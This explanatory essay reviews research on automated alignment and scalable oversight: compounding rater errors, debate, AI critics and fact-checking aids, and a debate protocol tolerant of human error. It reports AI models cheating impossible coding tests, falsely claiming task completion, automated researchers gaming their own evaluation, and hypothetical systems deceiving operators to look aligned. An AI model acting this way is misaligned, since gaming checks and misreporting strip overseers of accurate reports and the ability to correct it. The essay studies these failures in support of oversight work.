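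If developers use AI systems to improve the evaluators, people still have to judge the improvements. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, examines one such plan, in which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research and each generation helps establish whether the next is safe to deploy. The paper argues that even if no agent deliberately sabotages the work, the plan could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments.

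The concern is with tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a powerful one. Training on human approval rewards work that looks right, so the mistakes that remain are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents trained against the same reward model may also share its biases, so a second agent's opinion may be less independent than it seems.

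Review alone can produce some of this concentration. Suppose there are 100 mistakes, half obvious and half subtle, and each round of review has a 90% chance of finding each obvious mistake and a 10% chance of finding each subtle one. On average, the first round finds 50 mistakes, and 45 of the 50 that remain are subtle. The second round finds nine and the third four or five. Reviewers who find so few new mistakes might think they have nearly finished, but about 36 remain. Training on the reviewers' approval makes the problem worse if it teaches the agents to make more subtle mistakes.

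Errors can also accumulate when people combine studies that are individually sound. Suppose developers start with even odds that a new system is secretly pursuing its own goals, and ten studies each double the odds that it isn't. If the studies are independent, the final odds are 1,024 to 1, which puts the chance of hidden goals at about 0.1%. If all ten rest on one shared assumption and amount to a single study, the odds are only 2 to 1, and the chance of hidden goals is one in three. Bowkis and colleagues think such shared uncertainties are hard to spot, and expect them to become more common as agents produce more research than people can follow.

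Bowkis and colleagues present an argument without an experiment to test it, and most of their examples from current models are errors that people caught. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors like these are fairly easy to catch now, but expect them to become harder to catch as the work becomes harder to verify.

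Christiano argued in 2022 that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research and development. Bowkis and colleagues could accept this as a general rule, because their argument concerns exceptions to it. Much depends on how many of the judgements needed for alignment are exceptions, which nobody has measured. Bowkis and colleagues suggest starting by giving non-experts tasks that experts can judge reliably, and measuring how much different methods of oversight help. One such method is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge.

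### Problems that first appear when they are dangerous

Bowkis and colleagues accept that science usually recovers from bad judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to abandon it. This mistake harmed nobody while it lasted, but an overoptimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned system before anyone noticed the error.

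Yudkowsky made a related argument in items 12 to 14 of MIRI's list. According to item 12, high intelligence opens up new options, so some problems may not appear at safe levels of capability, or may return after a first patch has suppressed them. Something similar may already happen on a small scale with reward models, since training against one that has been corrected for length can increase whichever related flaw it still rewards.

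Item 13 is about a system that changes its behaviour to look more aligned and deceive its operators. Yudkowsky reasons that if we know nothing else, we should guess that this problem appears about midway through the alignment problems of superintelligence. Roughly half of them would then appear only after systems had begun to hide things from the people looking for problems. He allows that researchers could deliberately create later problems in the laboratory, but they would have to predict all the dangerous ones, reproduce each in the right form, and find solutions that still worked on the real problems.

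Yudkowsky acknowledges that the figure of one half is a guess from ignorance, so it should not carry much weight. Christiano objects on other grounds. He thinks researchers can study this kind of deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, people die of that problem and the later ones make no difference, but if they solve it, the later problems become visible and they can work on those. He also doubts that powerful abilities will arrive without warning, because training for impressive results works against systems that hide what they can do. Before a system can design molecular machines, others will have done something slightly less impressive.

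Item 14 concerns problems that may naturally appear first in fully dangerous situations, such as a system seeing that it could kill and replace its programmers. It was among the items on which the DeepMind team agreed most, but one member called it "misleadingly true" because researchers can create analogous examples before the first critical try. Such an example has to fool the system being tested, and that may get harder as systems get better at recognizing tests.

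On a related item, another DeepMind researcher asked why developers should rely on good behaviour carrying over to dangerous conditions when they could train for it under those conditions. Yudkowsky answers in item 10 that nobody can train a system by letting it produce lethal outputs and then penalizing it. Developers could train in stages so small that no single step is very dangerous, as Christiano expects. But at some stage a system becomes able to do irreversible harm, and from then on there may be no chance to correct an error that raters have missed.

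Many rater errors appear while models are still weak. The preference for confident prose, for example, already shows up with weak models, and developers have time to study it. Items 12 to 14 apply better to errors about outputs that weak models can't produce, such as a plan too complicated for any rater to follow. A panel that has become very good at judging today's answers may have had no practice at judging such a plan.

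### Ten failures that researchers already knew about

The best recent evidence for rapid correction is in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). Chen and colleagues built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and had them work on ten known failures in small open models. Five automated researchers worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again. The score for each failure came from three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues kept another benchmark hidden to test whether the improvement was real.

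For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. Anthropic reports that on deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favors the automated researchers, because they could keep the best of roughly 150 attempts while the humans couldn't revise the ideas they submitted. Still, the result suggests that repeated attempts are valuable when each one gets a reliable score. An earlier paper, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026), describes another automated agent that reduced known failures, including sycophancy.

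Chen and colleagues chose ten failures that researchers had studied widely and that a deployed model might plausibly show. Their descriptions do not trace any of the ten to rater error. Sycophancy comes closest to such a failure, and they measured it partly with tests from Sharma and colleagues. Another failure, answering confidently instead of admitting ignorance, resembles raters' preference for confident prose. Either could have come partly from ratings, but both can also arise in other ways, and the experiment did not examine the cause.

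Progress on sycophancy also seems to have been slower. In two runs used as comparisons for a stripped-down set-up, the full team of automated researchers closed 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap. Each figure comes from a single run, so both are rough.

The experiment met the detectability condition in advance because a benchmark already defined each failure. The benchmarks worked much like the answer key that an oracle for flagging hard prompts would need to correct a misled majority. Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly to avoid the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues, and they acknowledge that without a benchmark their automated researchers have nothing to work towards. Choosing the benchmarks also required human judgement. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each candidate to check that the labels were accurate, but they would have missed any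 mistake that they shared with everyone else.

The corrections also had side effects. The chosen methods lowered the models' scores for following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues' check for lost ability missed these drops because it could reliably detect only larger ones. The automated researchers also sometimes tried to exploit their own evaluation. A monitor caught them cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance. None of these attempts became a reported method.

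### Whether evaluators can keep up

Shah expects AI to speed up alignment research about as much as it speeds up capabilities research because the two are so similar, provided companies are willing to use enough computing power for it. He is less confident about governance because it requires different skills and the people who work on it may not want to use AI in the same way.

Chen and colleagues are more cautious about speed. Their automated researchers could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour on one processor. But some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and each attempt to correct one might need many such runs. Capabilities could advance faster simply because feedback on them is easier to get. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, said in a June 2026 interview that companies' alignment plans might work, but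 that he had found no compelling evidence that they would still work when systems go from human-level to superhuman (summarized in Reed, 2026).

One of Chen and colleagues' experiments had a weaker model correct a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. An automated audit covering all ten failures scored each attempt. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best attempt scored 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The two models were close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on a public capability index, so the weaker one was at little disadvantage. It also didn't have to judge behaviour itself, because the audit supplied the scores.

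## Tests of methods that help raters judge better

Chen and colleagues' automated researchers could correct failures quickly because benchmarks and audits supplied scores. Without such scores, developers have to rely on people's judgement, which they can try to improve by giving raters help from an AI system. Researchers call this scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people judge outputs they could not judge reliably unaided. The aim is to reduce h − u, the raters' own error.

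### What critiques and debate ask of a rater

An AI critic reads another model's answer and points out possible flaws. If the critic quotes the relevant passage from a cited source, a rater who would never have opened that source may see at once that it doesn't support the answer. This works only if the rater can tell valid objections from invalid ones. If developers train the critic on raters' approval, it may learn to raise objections that sound valid but aren't.

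Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue before a judge, and each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. A false conclusion has to rest on a false step, so an honest debater can point to that step, and the judge needs to check only that. The proposal assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly, and that people judge a single disputed step better than they judge a whole answer.

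The biases that these methods are supposed to correct could also make both assumptions false. For example, a rater who prefers confident answers may also prefer a confident critic or debater.

### Early experiments

The first debate experiments used people as both debaters and judges, on questions from the reading-comprehension test QuALITY. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where the debaters could read the story but the judge could not. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the debaters were skilled people,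 but not when GPT-4 debated. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many of the judges' errors in consultancy came from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence.

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters, again with a hidden text. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further, according to the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

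These results are encouraging, but debaters' quotations give the judge information from a story the judge can't see. The improvement may come from that information rather than from debate correcting a bias. Consultancy is also an easy method to beat. Consultants argue for the wrong answer half the time by design, so a judge who always believes them is right only half the time, whereas a developer's model is usually right more often than that.

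OpenAI's CriticGPT, a critic model from the same year, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the critic alone, according to *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025).

### Checking an answer and trusting it more

A useful test of any aid is whether people do better with it than by simply accepting the model's answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) applied this test in *Confirmation Bias* to an earlier success and to two experiments of their own.

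In a 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, conversations that ended in a right answer averaged 4.5 human turns, compared with 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong one. Accuracy was highest when the person took no turns. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model.

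Harder questions probably lead to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove that questioning the model did harm. But Recchia and colleagues think people succeeded partly by giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, for a score of 55%. If the model is right 70% of the time on every kind of question, the person can score 82% with this strategy, without catching any mistakes by examining the model's reasoning. Once the model can answer every question the person can, the strategy scores no better than the model alone.

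Conversation length made no difference on QuALITY. Participants could not finish the story in the five minutes they had, so they could rarely have known the answer themselves. The explanation therefore accounts for the MMLU results but not the QuALITY ones.

Recchia and colleagues then wrote or adapted difficult questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, a constructed language. Each question had two possible answers. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered four questions each after talking freely with GPT-3.5. Half also saw a one-turn debate, with a model-written argument for each answer.

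In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. For every question, they stated how likely each answer was, read GPT-4's answer, revised their estimate, spent about 20 minutes researching online, and gave a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of six things to check, which GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer.

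| Help available | People's accuracy | Model's accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-3.5 | 69% | 75% |
| Conversation and one-turn debate | 73% | 75% |
| GPT-4's answer and online research | 74% | 75% |
| The same, with suggested checks | 73% | 75% |

No group did better than GPT-3.5 alone. People who only talked to the model did significantly worse, so they must have rejected its right answers more often than they corrected its wrong ones. With the one-turn debate, people did about as well as the model.

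The suggested checks in the main experiment made no significant difference overall. In the first wave of 67 people, those who had the suggestions did worse on all three main measures, and their accuracy was 72%, against 74% for those without them. The second wave of 39 people did not show this effect. In another planned analysis of both waves, people with the suggestions raised their confidence in the correct answers slightly less than the others did. They moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was right, but just as far when it was wrong.

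The clearest harm was that participants in both groups trusted GPT-4's answer more after 20 minutes of research meant to test it, even on the questions it had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues measured confidence in log odds, and on that scale a person who weighed evidence correctly would on average lose confidence in wrong answers. The participants' written explanations suggest that confidence rose because many took the lack of a contradiction as support. One had found no information that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged only 39% of its suggested checks likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

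Participants drifted towards the model's answer whether or not it was correct, so the error is systematic. Stronger models could make this error worse. *Confirmation bias* (2025), the longer version of the paper, describes earlier research in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested simple aids with non-experts, and that their results are weak evidence about scalable oversight in general. Still, their participants moved further towards right answers than wrong ones. But researchers who compare debate only with a consultant who is wrong half the time will not find out whether simply accepting the model's answer would have worked just as well.

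### Evidence without a verdict

Google DeepMind has developed a method for assisting raters that passes this test. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers (2024) explained that her team wanted to prevent both over-trust, where a wrong assistant makes raters do worse than they would alone, and under-trust, where raters ignore a correct one. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues published the experiments in 2025.

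People hired online judged whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users was accurate. More careful raters had already supplied the reference labels. The hired raters were right 75.1% of the time, while an AI fact-checker that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time. Taking the majority of about five raters per sentence raised the human figure only to 80.6%. A majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time if every sentence had been equally hard and the raters had erred independently, so the raters must have made many of their mistakes on the same sentences.

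Jain and colleagues used the AI's judgments where its confidence was above 62% and gave the other 280 sentences to human raters. On those 280, the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The combination was right on 89.3% of all the sentences, more than the AI alone.

Next they divided raters into ten groups, one without help and nine that saw different parts of the AI's report on the doubtful sentences. Only the version that showed the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, significantly improved individual raters' accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the AI's unseen verdict was right, raters with the quotations were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for those without help. When the verdict was wrong, the quotations did not lower accuracy (64.0% with them, 61.5% without help).

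Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were correct up to 86% of the time when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters with no help, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. A debate version, which showed one full report for each verdict, did not help raters when the AI was right or hurt them when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored the reports. This was a weak version of debate because it allowed no rebuttals.

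Majority votes by people who saw the quotations were correct on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, which brought accuracy on the full set to 91.3%. Some of that improvement may be due to practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later wave, raters from the same pool judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly without help, up from 75.1%, and combining their votes with the AI's raised accuracy to 90.3%. By then the quotations no longer helped, and the full report with its verdict and confidence score made raters significantly less accurate.

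The method also leaves some mistakes that raters cannot correct. At 91.3% accuracy, about 167 of the 1,918 sentences still have the wrong label. By the same arithmetic, the AI fact-checker mislabelled about 125 of these with enough confidence that no person looked at them. A language model trained on such labels could learn to exploit the fact-checker's confident errors, and giving raters better help would not prevent this.

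### Debate before people with mistaken beliefs

False beliefs that a group of raters shares cause systematic errors, and debate has corrected some of these beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with strong views on COVID-19, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus and half of whom were sceptical. The participants judged factual claims before and after three rounds with GPT-4o, which either debated itself or acted as a single consultant. In both formats, GPT-4o could cite sources and the participants could ask questions.

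In 448 sessions of each kind, debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Both groups of judges gained about seven percentage points from debate. Judges with mainstream views switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of consultancy sessions. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct first answer, only about half of the judges kept it.

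Carro and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with stronger debaters (two copies of Claude Opus 4.5) and less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They recruited 507 people across five experiments, about half of whom began with a false general belief about the subject. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not change it significantly (51.3% to 48.8%).

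The percentages in the debate experiment fit a rise from 38 to 53 correct answers among 92 people, and 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than chance. People who start below 50% will also improve if an argument merely makes them doubt their beliefs and guess. Debate evidently weakened false beliefs, but it is less certain that it helped people reliably recognize true ones.

Voting helped after the debate. The accuracy of small groups that weighted each vote by the person's confidence rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. This fits the jury theorems, since the debate had raised the average member's accuracy from below 50% to above it. Discussing the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further.

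Neither study used debaters trained to win over their human judges, and any remaining bias would matter most under such training. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. They found that rhetoric aimed at human biases shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. They had kept only debates in which the rhetoric swayed at least one AI judge, so the average effect of such rhetoric might be smaller. But training would similarly select for rhetoric that sways judges, because it reinforces whatever wins.

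Recognizing the rhetoric seemed to protect people from being swayed by it. The 88 participants who identified the side that used it chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they were a minority, and people who already doubted a side may have found its rhetoric easier to spot.

The evidence from human judges is therefore strongest for quotations without a verdict, which helped inexperienced fact-checkers, and for debate, which helped people with mistaken beliefs. Neither method made judges reliable on hard cases. In Rahman and colleagues' study, 30% of judgements after a debate were still wrong, which leaves an optimizer many errors to exploit.

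### Training against an AI judge

So far, the evidence that debate can protect a model during training comes from experiments with AI judges. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems. Its solutions were judged by a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

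When the judge saw only the solution, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones then stayed about the same, and accuracy held near its peak. The peak was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained directly on the right answers. Keeping accuracy near its peak matters more than the two extra points, since developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

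Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques until it won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also stopped the critic from explaining complicated flaws. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. A length limit works because researchers already know about the bias towards length, but they may not know about subtler biases.

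Results from AI judges may also not hold for human judges. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the fall was not quite statistically significant. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier research comparing four kinds of oversight game. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method did worse as the overseen system grew stronger.

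### A debate that allows for wrong answers

Mathematical proofs about debate often assume that human judges make no errors. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, they model the task as a computation that occasionally takes a person's judgement as input, and they treat these judgements as correct by definition. This makes h − u zero, so the proofs can't be used to answer item 20.

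In May 2025, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute proposed a form of debate that accounts for systematic human error. They gave a theoretical argument for it but reported no experiments. The proposal starts from an ideal procedure, M, which settles a hard question by breaking it into smaller ones until people can answer each of them. Running M in full would require far too many human answers. Debate reduces that number by having the debaters argue over where the breakdown goes wrong, so that a person answers only the questions the debaters end up disputing.

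The person is modelled mathematically as a "human oracle", H: X → ΔY. For each question in X, H gives a probability for each possible answer in Y, because the same person may answer differently on different days. M can deal with random errors by repeating a question, but it can avoid a systematic error only by reaching its conclusion through other questions. This is a demanding requirement, because nobody can specify which questions M should avoid.

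The proposal requires less. It begins with a procedure that would be safe if people made only random errors, and adds the assumption that people are wrong about at most a small fraction ε of questions:

Pr(H is wrong about x) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ

Here μ is a probability distribution over questions. The errors can be anywhere, and nobody needs to know where. The rules of the debate then change as follows:

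1. Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob tries to show that it is false.
2. Bob chooses a classifier R that marks some questions for rejection.
3. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to the person, Bob can replace the answer with any other.
4. R may mark at most a fraction ε of questions, measured by μ.

Suppose Alice's claim is false, and she could win only because people misjudge certain questions. Those questions make up at most an ε-fraction of the total, so Bob can mark them, correct the answers and win. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that still works despite errors on any ε-fraction of questions.

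However, Bob can also overwrite correct answers. If a true claim depends on one question, he can defeat the claim by overwriting the answer to that question, so Alice needs several independent arguments. If she has three, each sufficient by itself and each resting on a different 0.5% of questions, then with ε = 1% Bob can spoil two of them and Alice wins with the third. A claim may still be true when Alice loses, so the method approves fewer false claims but also rejects more true ones.

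Real debaters have limited computing power, so Bob could mark only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently. Yudkowsky worries mainly about "compactly describable" errors, which a limited Bob would find easiest to mark, provided he knows about them.

Even an efficient description of R may be too large to write down, because it has to cover every question that could arise. The cross-examination version replaces it with a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff:

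1. Developers save the state of Bob after he has seen the original question. This copy is Cliff.
2. They draw sample questions from μ and ask Cliff whether he would reject each one, resetting him every time so that one answer cannot influence the next. With ε = 1%, he should reject about 10 in 1,000 at most.
3. Alice and Bob debate. Both start from Cliff's state, so both can predict what he would reject.
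4. When the debate reaches a question for the person, developers ask Cliff about it. If he rejects it, Bob can overwrite the person's answer.

Cliff has to work out before the debate which questions will matter, and this could be very hard. Building him up gradually during the debate might help, but different branches of the argument can lead to overlapping questions, and the proposal leaves open how to divide the allowance between them.

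### Which questions the one per cent covers

The assumption means little until someone specifies μ. With ε = 1%, a person answers twenty questions drawn independently from μ all correctly with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. But debaters choose their questions, and one defending a false claim has an incentive to choose all twenty from the 1% that the person gets wrong. The person would then answer every question wrongly, even though the assumption still holds.

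One option is to let μ be the distribution of questions that people normally face. The overwriting rule then defeats the steering, because Bob can mark the whole faulty 1% and correct all twenty answers. However, nobody knows this distribution exactly. Even if they did, questions that are rare in ordinary life might together make up less than 1% of μ. Bob could then overwrite every answer to them, right or wrong, so Alice could never establish a claim that depends on them. Advice from a very capable system may often depend on such questions. The proposal's defenders accept that if it does, developers could get more done with less cautious methods.

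The other option is to let μ describe the questions that trained debaters ask, which developers can observe directly. But this distribution changes as the debaters learn, much as the total error ω in Shi and colleagues' theorem can grow during optimization. If the debaters discover the questions people get wrong and concentrate on them, people will be wrong about far more than 1% of what they are asked, and the assumption will be false.

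An analogy from computer science shows how restrictive the rule could be. Suppose an oracle that knows whether any computer program eventually stops replaces the person, and Alice and Bob debate whether one program does. The answers relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all the answers the oracle could give. If Bob chooses what to mark after hearing the question, he can overwrite all the relevant answers, and Alice can win only if she can prove her claim without the oracle. Human questions may be less isolated from one another, but a debate about an unusual plan could have the same problem.

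Critics also object that developers can't measure ε without ground truth, which is missing for many of the questions developers most want people to answer. One reply is that experts with plenty of time could answer a sample of questions drawn from μ, and developers could compare their answers with those of ordinary judges. About 300 answers with no disagreements would support an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence. But the comparison would miss any errors that the experts share with ordinary judges. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, argue that researchers have studied the cognitive and social properties of human judgements in alignment far too little, so there is little evidence on how common such shared errors are.

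Another reply is to make the system as cautious as it can be while still making progress. Developers would raise ε, the error rate they allow for, until the system stopped making progress on a task such as safety research, then lower it slightly. The proposal's defenders admit that this is not ideal. The method finds the largest error rate that developers can allow for without stopping progress, and people's real error rate may be higher.
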